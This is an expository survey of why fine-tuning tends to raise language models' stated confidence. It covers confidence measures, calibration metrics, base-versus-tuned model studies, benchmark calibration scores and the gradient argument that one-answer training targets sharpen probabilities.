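# Why fine-tuning tends to make language models state higher confidence

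## How a language model's confidence is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pretraining), then train it further on example answers, human judgments or automatic checks so that it answers questions and follows requests (fine-tuning). After pretraining, a model's confidence tends to roughly match how often it is right. After fine-tuning, its confidence usually rises, often by more than its accuracy does. Researchers disagree about whether almost any fine-tuning has this effect, and why, partly because there are several ways to measure confidence, and they can give different results for the same answer.

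### Prediction, entropy and temperature

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. To write an answer, the software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Long answers therefore have low probabilities even when their content is not in doubt, so researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

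Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{t}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that actually came next in the training text and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the loss at that position is 0.105 (using natural logarithms). At 0.25 the loss is 1.39, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

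Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Four options at 25% each have an entropy of 2 bits. If one option has 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Researchers call the loss of this spread during training "entropy collapse."

Temperature changes how spread out the probabilities are without any training. The software divides every score by the temperature, T, before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so they sum to 1. If three options have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, they become 91%, 7% and 2% at T = 0.5, and 52%, 28% and 20% at T = 2. Near T = 0, the model gives its top option every time.

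### The training stages

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, describes the usual training sequence. Pretraining comes first and produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?"

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to respond as an assistant by applying the same cross-entropy loss to example answers, usually counting only the answer's tokens. OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, while Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used about a million, mostly written by other models.

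Preference tuning starts from judgments of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these judgments, then tune the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model. *WildTrace* (2026) describes it as raising the likelihood of the preferred response over the less preferred one.

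Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a checker, such as a program that compares a math solution with the known result. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, samples several answers to the same prompt and rewards each one relative to the others.

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher. The student can train on text that the teacher wrote, or it can match the teacher's full distribution at each token. In the second case, the teacher's probabilities replace the single observed token as the target in the cross-entropy loss. Distillation is on-policy when the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. Several recent recipes, including those of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, use on-policy distillation to merge many specialised teachers into one student.

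Developers fine-tune models in different ways, repeating and reordering the stages. A released assistant has normally been through several stages, so comparing it with its base model shows their combined effect but not which stage was responsible.

### Five readings of one answer

Suppose someone asks a model what year the Suez Canal opened, and it correctly answers 1869. The percentages that follow are invented, but the methods for obtaining them are all commonly used.

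Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. It works well on multiple-choice questions, where a single token, the letter, stands for each option. In free text, the probability of an answer is split among the different ways of wording it. For example, the model might assign 45% to "1869" and nearly all the rest to "The canal opened in 1869" and its variants. The token probability of "1869" would then be 45%, even though the model assigns almost no probability to any other year.

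In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced a measure called P(True). They showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and used the probability of (A) as the model's confidence. A probability of 70%, for example, means 70% confidence that the proposed answer is true. With no worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities clustered near 50% and were poorly calibrated. Including twenty examples improved them a good deal.

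Sampled agreement measures confidence without access to the model's probabilities. The researcher asks the model the same question ten times and counts the answers that mean the same thing. If nine of the ten answers are 1869, the confidence is 90%. This figure depends on the sampling temperature, since near zero all ten answers would agree regardless of the model's probability distribution.

When asked to state its confidence as a percentage, a model generates "95%" the same way it generates any other text. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) observed in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that the models they tested favoured multiples of five.

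Hedging words, as in "I believe it opened in 1869", have to be converted into numbers, and people convert them differently. An English reader might put "I believe" at 65%. Terranova and colleagues asked annotators in seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase conveyed. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest phrases than most others did, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest.

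The same answer has now produced confidence figures of 45%, 70%, 90%, 95% and 65%, and the gaps can be as wide in practice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) measured GPT-4.1's confidence in two ways for the same 554 placements in a task with images. The average token probability was 97.3%, while the average confidence the model stated when asked was 54.7%. Since 53% of the placements were correct, the model looks very overconfident by the first measure and almost perfectly calibrated by the second. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluations should always specify which confidence signal they test, because users rely on what a model says, while developers with access to its probabilities can use those directly.

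### Scoring confidence against accuracy

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The simplest check is the confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. If a model gives ten answers, each with 90% confidence, and six are correct, its accuracy is 60% and the gap is +30 points. A positive gap means the model is overconfident, and a negative gap means it is underconfident.

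Errors in opposite directions cancel in the gap. A model that is 20 points too sure on the hard half of a test and 20 points too unsure on the easy half has a gap of zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averaging the size of the mismatch across them:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\big|$$

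where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $b$. In the example all ten answers share a bin, and the ECE is 0.30. The value depends on how one draws the bins. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, cut the scale into ten equal widths and warn that the choice affects the result, whereas Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin. Some researchers also score every option of a multiple-choice question and others only the chosen one, so ECE figures from two papers are seldom directly comparable.

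The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean of $(p_i - y_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the ten answers it comes to 0.33. Had the model given 60% each time, the score would have been 0.24, and lower is better. This holds generally: if an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model reports $p$, the expected score is

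$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $p = q$. A score with this property, that the forecaster does best on average by reporting its true probability, is a proper scoring rule. The property is easy to lose. If the penalty were the plain distance between $p$ and $y$, a forecaster with a 60% chance of being right would do best to claim 100%. The logarithm in the cross-entropy loss does make a proper rule, and that is the starting point for explanations of why pretraining can produce calibrated probabilities.

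A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. In a footnote, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% confidence. How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. The ten answers at 90% score 0.5 because they all have the same confidence.

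A model can therefore become more confident, become more overconfident or lose discrimination, each without the others. The table shows a calibrated set of ten answers and versions of it altered in different ways.

| Ten answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: five at 80% (four right), five at 40% (two right) | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
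| More confident and more accurate: five at 100% (all right), five at 60% (three right) | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| More confident, no more accurate: five at 100% (four right), five at 60% (two right) | 80% | 60% | +20 points | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| One confidence for everything: ten at 60% (six right) | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

A model's confidence can rise by 20 points without making it overconfident if its accuracy rises by the same amount. If accuracy stays the same, the whole increase is overconfidence, but the model still ranks its answers in the same order, and subtracting 20 points from each confidence score would correct the error. If the model instead gives all ten answers the same confidence, no rescaling can recover a ranking. The Brier score is 0.24 in both of the last two cases, so AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, is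 worth reporting too.

GPT-4.1's overconfidence in its placements was mostly repairable. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reports that raising the temperature of the token probabilities to 16.5, a very large correction, cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from +44 points to roughly zero, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.644 to 0.623. ECE fell only to 0.157, because the remaining overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out in the gap but not in ECE. In a short experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely restored calibration in a model tuned with RLHF, but they cautioned that heavier training might do damage that no temperature could undo. Stated confidence can also fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when a prompt merely asks for a percentage,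 instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

Not all fine-tuned models are overconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues collected stated confidence from 15 commercial models of the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 to 3.1 generations on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question and had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking answers at random and always stating 25% confidence.

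### Stated numbers against the alternatives

In 2023 the most widely used models had all been trained with RLHF. There were signs that this made their token probabilities less reliable, and several of their makers did not disclose those probabilities. Tian and colleagues therefore asked the models to state their confidence. ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat each answered up to 1,000 questions from each of three sets (trivia, school science and common misconceptions), giving a best guess with a probability between 0 and 1. On trivia, using the stated probability instead of the conventional reading lowered ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.140 to 0.068 and GPT-4's from 0.078 to 0.024. On science questions, asking for one guess helped little, but asking for several, with a probability for each, helped much more. GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.201 with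 one guess, 0.140 with two and 0.056 with four. Reasoning step by step before answering did not help.

The result became a standard citation for the view that tuned models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their token probabilities, but the finding is somewhat narrower. Because the closed models gave no access to token probabilities, Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten samples per question, grouping answers with the same meaning. Their baseline was therefore a form of sampled agreement. Stated confidence also did not always do better than this baseline. Claude 1's stated numbers were worse calibrated on science questions (0.265 against 0.216), and Llama-2's had a lower ECE on trivia but a worse Brier score, even after temperature scaling. Stated confidence could still be poorly calibrated, as on common misconceptions, where GPT-4's confidence in a single stated guess had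 an ECE of 0.35.

Later comparisons have produced different rankings. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on a hard multiple-choice benchmark and found that hedging words, scored by a separate model, beat both token probabilities and stated numbers on calibration and discrimination. Part of this advantage may be an artefact, because small models often failed to follow the instructions, the scoring model marked those replies as uncertain, and many of them happened to be wrong. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 models on multiple-choice questions and ranked token probability best and stated numbers worst. When they removed the answer options, hedging words had a lower ECE than token probability (0.490 against 0.537), though both errors are too large for either measure to be reliable.

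*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that, on one multiple-choice test, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probability in English but clearly worse in African languages (0.561 against 0.429). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) covers models trained to reason at length before answering. It reports that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than agreement between sampled answers did at the same number of samples. With two samples per mathematics question, the AUROC was 0.73 for stated confidence, 0.71 for agreement and 0.84 for the average of the two.

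A model's stated confidence also depends on small details of how an answer is presented. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six instruction-tuned models the same answers twice, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. The models stated confidence 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own reply.

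*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives the clearest account of why comparisons between token probability and stated confidence conflict. The study used five instruction-tuned models and four question sets. It kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grading fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring the answer's token probability. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The first was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and the second was above accuracy in all 20, so the same model counts as underconfident or overconfident on the same answers depending on the prompt. Token probability also separated correct answers from incorrect ones better after the original prompt, with an AUROC of 0.757 compared with 0.568 after the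 bare question and 0.702 for stated confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the prompt changed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated.

When Kim and Kang repeated the exercise on the base versions of the five models, the calibration comparison shifted clearly in 11 combinations, compared with 19 for the tuned versions. Base and tuned models differ in how strongly their confidence readings respond to a prompt, so if a before-and-after comparison uses only one prompt, some of that difference can look like a change in confidence.

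## What changes in confidence between base models and their fine-tuned versions

### The first measurements

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic measured the token probabilities of base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, including MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects, and TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included worked examples.

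Calibration also depended on how the questions were formatted. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. The claim that base models are calibrated was therefore first based on results from one favourable question format.

Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked very badly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three separate evaluations. A correction of that size implies a large distortion. For example, if the best of four options deserves 60% and the others share the rest equally, a model that needs a temperature of 2.5 would give the best option about 93%. Because the same temperature worked on all three evaluations, the training seems to have sharpened the model's probabilities by a similar amount on each. The researchers were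 not surprised, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. They also pointed to earlier tests of gender bias, in which RLHF models had scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

A single temperature is not always enough to correct calibration. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, observed that RLHF shifts calibration by varying degrees, and developed a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token. It improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. Temperature also has little effect on how confident a model's wording sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found in one experiment that models still preferred emphatic phrases to hedges at the maximum temperature.

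OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known illustration of the change, a pair of calibration plots for GPT-4 on part of MMLU. The model was highly calibrated after pretraining but significantly less so after the later stages of training, which OpenAI calls post-training. A loss of ability probably doesn't explain this, because the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice sections of the exams OpenAI tried.

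Calibration also varied widely between OpenAI's models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

The finding has since come to be treated as a general rule. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, from September 2026, cites the GPT-4 report for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. But the early evidence was fairly narrow, consisting of token probabilities on lettered answer options from two companies' models.

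### Separating the training from the chat format

The early comparisons changed the prompt format as well as the training. A base model receives plain text, while a tuned model normally receives a chat template, which marks each passage as coming from the user or the assistant. The template alone might make a model sound more confident, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of open models in three conditions: the base model on plain text, the tuned model on the same plain text, and the tuned model with its chat template. The first two conditions differ only in training, and the last two differ only in the template. The table gives their results for token probabilities on MMLU.

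| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned on plain text | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
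| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The tuned models were more accurate but worse calibrated in all six pairs. On average, training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 0.027 of ECE, so training accounts for about five-sixths of the total increase in ECE.

The size of the increase varied greatly. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE roughly doubled, while Gemma 3 4B's rose almost sevenfold, to a value nearly equal to its error rate of 41.9%. That is what one would expect from a model that gives almost every chosen answer close to 100%. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options of each question. Calculated that way, a model with this accuracy that was certain of every choice would score only 0.21, so the published values appear to cover the chosen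 answers alone.)

A model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate, so the ratio of ECE to error rate indicates how close each model comes to that extreme. The ratio is about 100% and 96% for the tuned Gemma models, 89% and 82% for the Qwen models, and 54% and 53% for the Llama models. The base models range from 12% to 38%. Within each family, the small and large models have similar ratios, although their accuracies differ by 10 to 16 points. This suggests that a developer's training recipe matters more than model size, but three families provide only weak evidence.

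Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models for their confidence, to check whether the pattern depended on token probabilities. They presented the four options one at a time and obtained the model's confidence in each as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". In all 18 combinations of model and method, the base version had a lower ECE than the tuned version, whether or not the tuned version used its template. Using the template raised the tuned version's ECE in 12 of the combinations and lowered it in the other six.

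### The same answer from the model or from the user

The template matters more when it determines whose answer the model is rating. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the model's confidence in answers placed in its own reply with its confidence in the same answers placed in the user's message. The difference was 18 points for stated percentages, 16 points for P(True) and 27 points for the phrases.

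Only one of the four options for each question is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was instead between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

Sycophancy, language models' common tendency to defer to the user's opinions, would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call their finding "ownership bias." They interpret it to mean that a model takes the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, since otherwise it would have given a different one.

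The design leaves some doubt about that interpretation. The experimenters presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so at least three were answers it would not have picked. The test therefore measures how a model reacts to an answer's place in the conversation, not whether it trusts a choice it made. One prompt also asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer," and that wording may explain part of the difference.

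The effect also varies by model and dataset. For confidence stated as a percentage on MMLU, it ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. The same Qwen model showed a difference of less than one point on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On average, the effect still had the same direction for mathematics, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without answer options. It also had the same direction for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which stated 11 points more confidence in its own answers on MMLU.

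| Average ECE across the six models on MMLU | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, plain text | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Tuned with template, answer in the model's reply | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned with template, answer in the user's message | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Moving the answer into the user's message removed about five-sixths of the difference between base and tuned models in stated percentages. Any general drop in confidence would have produced some of this improvement, because three-quarters of the rated answers were wrong. On the MMLU questions without options, where the model rated only one answer, the change still lowered the ECE of percentages by 0.148 on average. For P(True), however, the tuned models remained twice as badly calibrated as the base models even with the answer in the user's message. The speaker's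 role therefore explains a good part of the excess confidence, but not all of it.

### When higher confidence improves calibration

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three more pairs on MMLU, ARC-Easy (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They first recorded the option that each model gave the highest probability. In a second prompt, they showed the model the question with that "selected answer" and asked for a number between 0 and 1 giving the probability that the answer was correct. Each arrow in the table runs from the base model to its tuned version.

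| Test and model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5 7B | 80.6% → 81.6% | 49.6% → 60.4% | 0.353 → 0.228 | 0.069 → 0.113 |
| ARC-Easy, Mistral 7B | 80.1% → 83.4% | 76.6% → 93.8% | 0.108 → 0.119 | 0.084 → 0.102 |
| ARC-Easy, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 0.330 → 0.085 | 0.080 → 0.085 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8% → 71.7% | 59.8% → 68.7% | 0.408 → 0.298 | 0.044 → 0.213 |
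| MMLU, Mistral 7B | 59.6% → 59.7% | 84.9% → 91.5% | 0.366 → 0.354 | 0.012 → 0.223 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 0.166 → 0.237 | 0.005 → 0.059 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2% → 82.5% | 27.4% → 39.0% | 0.591 → 0.470 | 0.016 → 0.127 |
| CommonsenseQA, Mistral 7B | 57.4% → 69.2% | 47.9% → 92.2% | 0.249 → 0.276 | 0.051 → 0.152 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.8% → 75.9% | 46.8% → 91.1% | 0.240 → 0.159 | 0.077 → 0.115 |

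Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons, by 25 points on average, while accuracy rose by 2.5. The calibration of token probabilities worsened in all nine, as expected from the GPT-4 plots, but the calibration of stated confidence improved in six.

The reason is that the base models stated less confidence than their accuracy warranted in eight of the nine comparisons. Averaged over all nine, they stated 54% confidence and were right 72% of the time. The tuned models stated 80% and were right 75% of the time, so a large rise in confidence turned considerable underconfidence into mild overconfidence. In the three comparisons where calibration got worse, the base model's stated confidence was 4 to 16 points below its accuracy, and the tuned model's was 10 to 23 points above. Tuned Qwen still stated too little confidence on all three tests.

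The usual claim that fine-tuning makes models overconfident and worsens their calibration holds for token probabilities on multiple-choice questions in every pair in both studies. The calibration of stated confidence also changed in both studies, but in different directions, largely because they scored different sets of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues collected ratings of all four options, of which a quarter are right. Proskurina and colleagues collected ratings of chosen answers only, of which about three-quarters were right. If tuning moved a model from always stating 50% to always stating 90%, the same change would raise its ECE from 0.25 to 0.65 on the first kind of test and lower it from 0.25 to 0.15 on the second.

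A lower ECE doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become better at judging its answers. Base Llama's mean stated confidence was between 47% and 49% on each of the three tests. Tuned Llama's was between 90% and 92%, while its accuracy ranged from 68% to 82%. Tuning seems to have replaced one nearly fixed number with another, and ECE was low on ARC-Easy because accuracy there happened to be close to the new number. On MMLU, tuned Qwen's mean confidence was within 3 points of its accuracy because its overconfidence on some answers largely offset its underconfidence on others, but its ECE was 0.298.

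It is also unclear how well a base model's stated number reflects its confidence in its answer. The prompt contained no worked examples, and P(True) also clustered near 50% under that condition. Llama's 49% may be a plausible way to fill in a blank rather than a low estimate of the chance that its answer is correct. If so, part of the rise in stated confidence comes from the model learning to answer the question about confidence.

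The increases in stated confidence also did not match the changes in how concentrated the models' probabilities were. Proskurina and colleagues measured the entropy of each model's probabilities over the answer options, on a scale where 1 means all options are equally likely. For Llama on ARC-Easy, entropy hardly changed, from 0.188 to 0.173, while stated confidence rose by 41 points. For Qwen on MMLU, entropy fell from 0.430 to 0.131, but stated confidence rose by only 9 points. Explaining why tuning concentrates a model's probability on one answer therefore does not necessarily explain why the model states higher confidence.

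Tuning also made the models' reasoning more uniform. When the researchers sampled five explanations for each answer, the tuned models' explanations resembled one another more closely than the base models' did in all nine comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, the difference remained when the base and tuned models chose the same answer and their explanations were the same length.

Models that accept images follow the pattern less reliably. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared LLaVA and Qwen-VL before and after fine-tuning, using several sets of questions about pictures. Calibration got worse on some sets but improved on more, so the researchers doubted a direct link between fine-tuning and calibration in such models.

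### Calibration scores of the leading models

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark that provides the most widely used calibration figures for current models. Developed with the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, it has 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in many subjects. Models state a confidence with each answer. The benchmark uses root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. When the benchmark appeared, the models tested were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80 points.

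By late 2026 the highest accuracy on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had risen to 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39 points. The next two models were almost equally accurate, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points. In Scale AI's figures from February 2026, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.4% with an error of 46 points, GPT-5 Pro 31.6% with 49, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 24.4% with 67.

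Much of the improvement in calibration since early 2025 could have come from higher accuracy, without any model stating lower confidence. A model that always stated 90% would have a calibration error of 80 points at 10% accuracy but only 35 points at 55%. However, the model with an error of 20 points must have stated at most about 67% on average, because a root-mean-square error cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. By the same calculation, the most accurate model could have averaged as much as 94%.

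Similarly capable tuned models have differed in how overconfident they are for some time. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of August 2025, two models with accuracies of 21.6% and 20.3% had calibration errors of 72 and 34 points. Earlier that year, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that o3 and o4-mini, both reasoning models, had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors. Heavy fine-tuning evidently does not determine how overconfident a model is.

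The choice of questions inflates the errors. Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if several leading models got it wrong, or did no better than chance if it was multiple choice. That rule favours questions on which models are confidently wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 46 points on this exam, but was underconfident on the unpublished questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues used. Models that are confident in their answers also don't necessarily rate their own abilities highly. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found that recent models underestimate their general capabilities, with the flagship Claude Fable 5.2 rating itself about level with the much smaller Haiku 5.5.

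These scores can't show the effect of fine-tuning, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not publish the base versions of these models. If a tuned model has a calibration error of 39 points, fine-tuning worsened its calibration if the base model's error was 5 points, but improved it if the error was 60. Comparing models from different companies doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning either, because the models also differ in size and pretraining data.

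### What released pairs leave mixed together

Open models with a public base version avoid that problem, so most of the evidence comes from them. But comparing the base model with its fine-tuned version shows only the combined effect of several training stages, any of which could plausibly raise confidence.

The two studies also contain fewer independent cases than comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six pairs of models from three developers, and Proskurina and colleagues made nine comparisons using three pairs. Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B and models from the Qwen family. If one developer's recipe has an unusual effect, that effect recurs in every comparison involving that developer's models.

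A base model can already have trained on the kind of material developers use in fine-tuning. For example, OpenAI put part of the GSM8K training set, which contains worked questions and answers, into GPT-4's pretraining data. The fine-tuned version of such a model differs from the base only in having had more of this training, so comparing the two could understate the effect of fine-tuning.

The two versions also do not always rate the same answers, because each model in the study by Proskurina and colleagues rated the option it had selected. Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 57% to 69%, so it changed its choice on at least 12% of the questions, and some of the rise in its confidence may have been justified. Restricting the comparison to questions where both versions chose the same option would remove this difference. The researchers did this for the explanations but not for stated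 confidence.

Separating the effects of the fine-tuning stages requires checkpoints from partway through training, which most releases lack. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses a version of Mistral 7B with public checkpoints from before fine-tuning, after SFT and after DPO. Only the DPO checkpoint was badly miscalibrated.

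## The view that training on single correct answers sharpens the model

Each example in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pairs a request with one answer. The training target gives that answer a probability of 100% and every other answer 0%, even if the answer is uncertain. This property is called label sharpness. On this view, a model trained on such targets learns to put nearly all its probability on one answer, including on questions it often gets wrong.

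### The gradient of a one-answer target

Suppose a model gives each possible answer $k$ a score $z_k$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If the target is answer $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Differentiating with respect to the scores gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \ \text{ for every other answer } k.$$

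Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss. The target's score rises in proportion to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the target's probability, and every other score falls in proportion to its own probability. The upward push is 0.75 when the target's probability is 0.25, 0.1 when it is 0.9, and 0.01 when it is 0.99. It reaches zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite scores can produce.

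The formula stays the same after the right answer becomes the model's top choice. With four options, an answer can lead with a probability of 0.3. Further training on that question can't improve accuracy there, but the push is still 0.7. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) point out in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* that the loss can still fall after every right answer is on top and no errors remain. To keep lowering it, the model has to make its scores larger. With two options, raising the right answer's probability from 90% to 99% to 99.9% widens the gap between the scores from 2.2 to 4.6 to 6.9. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) had already warned in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* that one-answer targets encourage such gaps and make a model too confident.

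### Generalising and memorising

Pretraining also gives the model a single correct answer at each position, the token that comes next in the text, yet it often produces well-calibrated models. Training on single answers therefore can't be enough by itself to cause overconfidence.

Suppose a training set contains 100 yes-or-no questions that the model can't tell apart, and the answer is "yes" to 60 of them. The model has to give "yes" the same probability $p$ every time. The 60 questions push its score up by $1-p$ each, and the other 40 push it down by $p$ each, so the total push is

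$$60(1-p) - 40p = 60 - 100p,$$

which is zero at $p = 0.6$. Each target is completely certain, but together they teach the model the right probability. The average loss is 0.67 at that point and would be 0.98 if the model said 0.9, as one would expect of a proper scoring rule.

If the model can instead recognise each question by its wording, it can give each one its own probability. Training then pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1 on the 60 "yes" questions and towards 0 on the 40 "no" questions, and the average loss approaches zero. That is much lower than 0.67, so a model with enough capacity and enough passes through the data will tend towards this solution.

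Memorisation hurts performance on new questions of the same kind. The model that generalised gives the answer "yes" with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. If the model that memorised copies the answer to the most similar-looking training question, and the similarity is accidental, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, with confidence near 100%.

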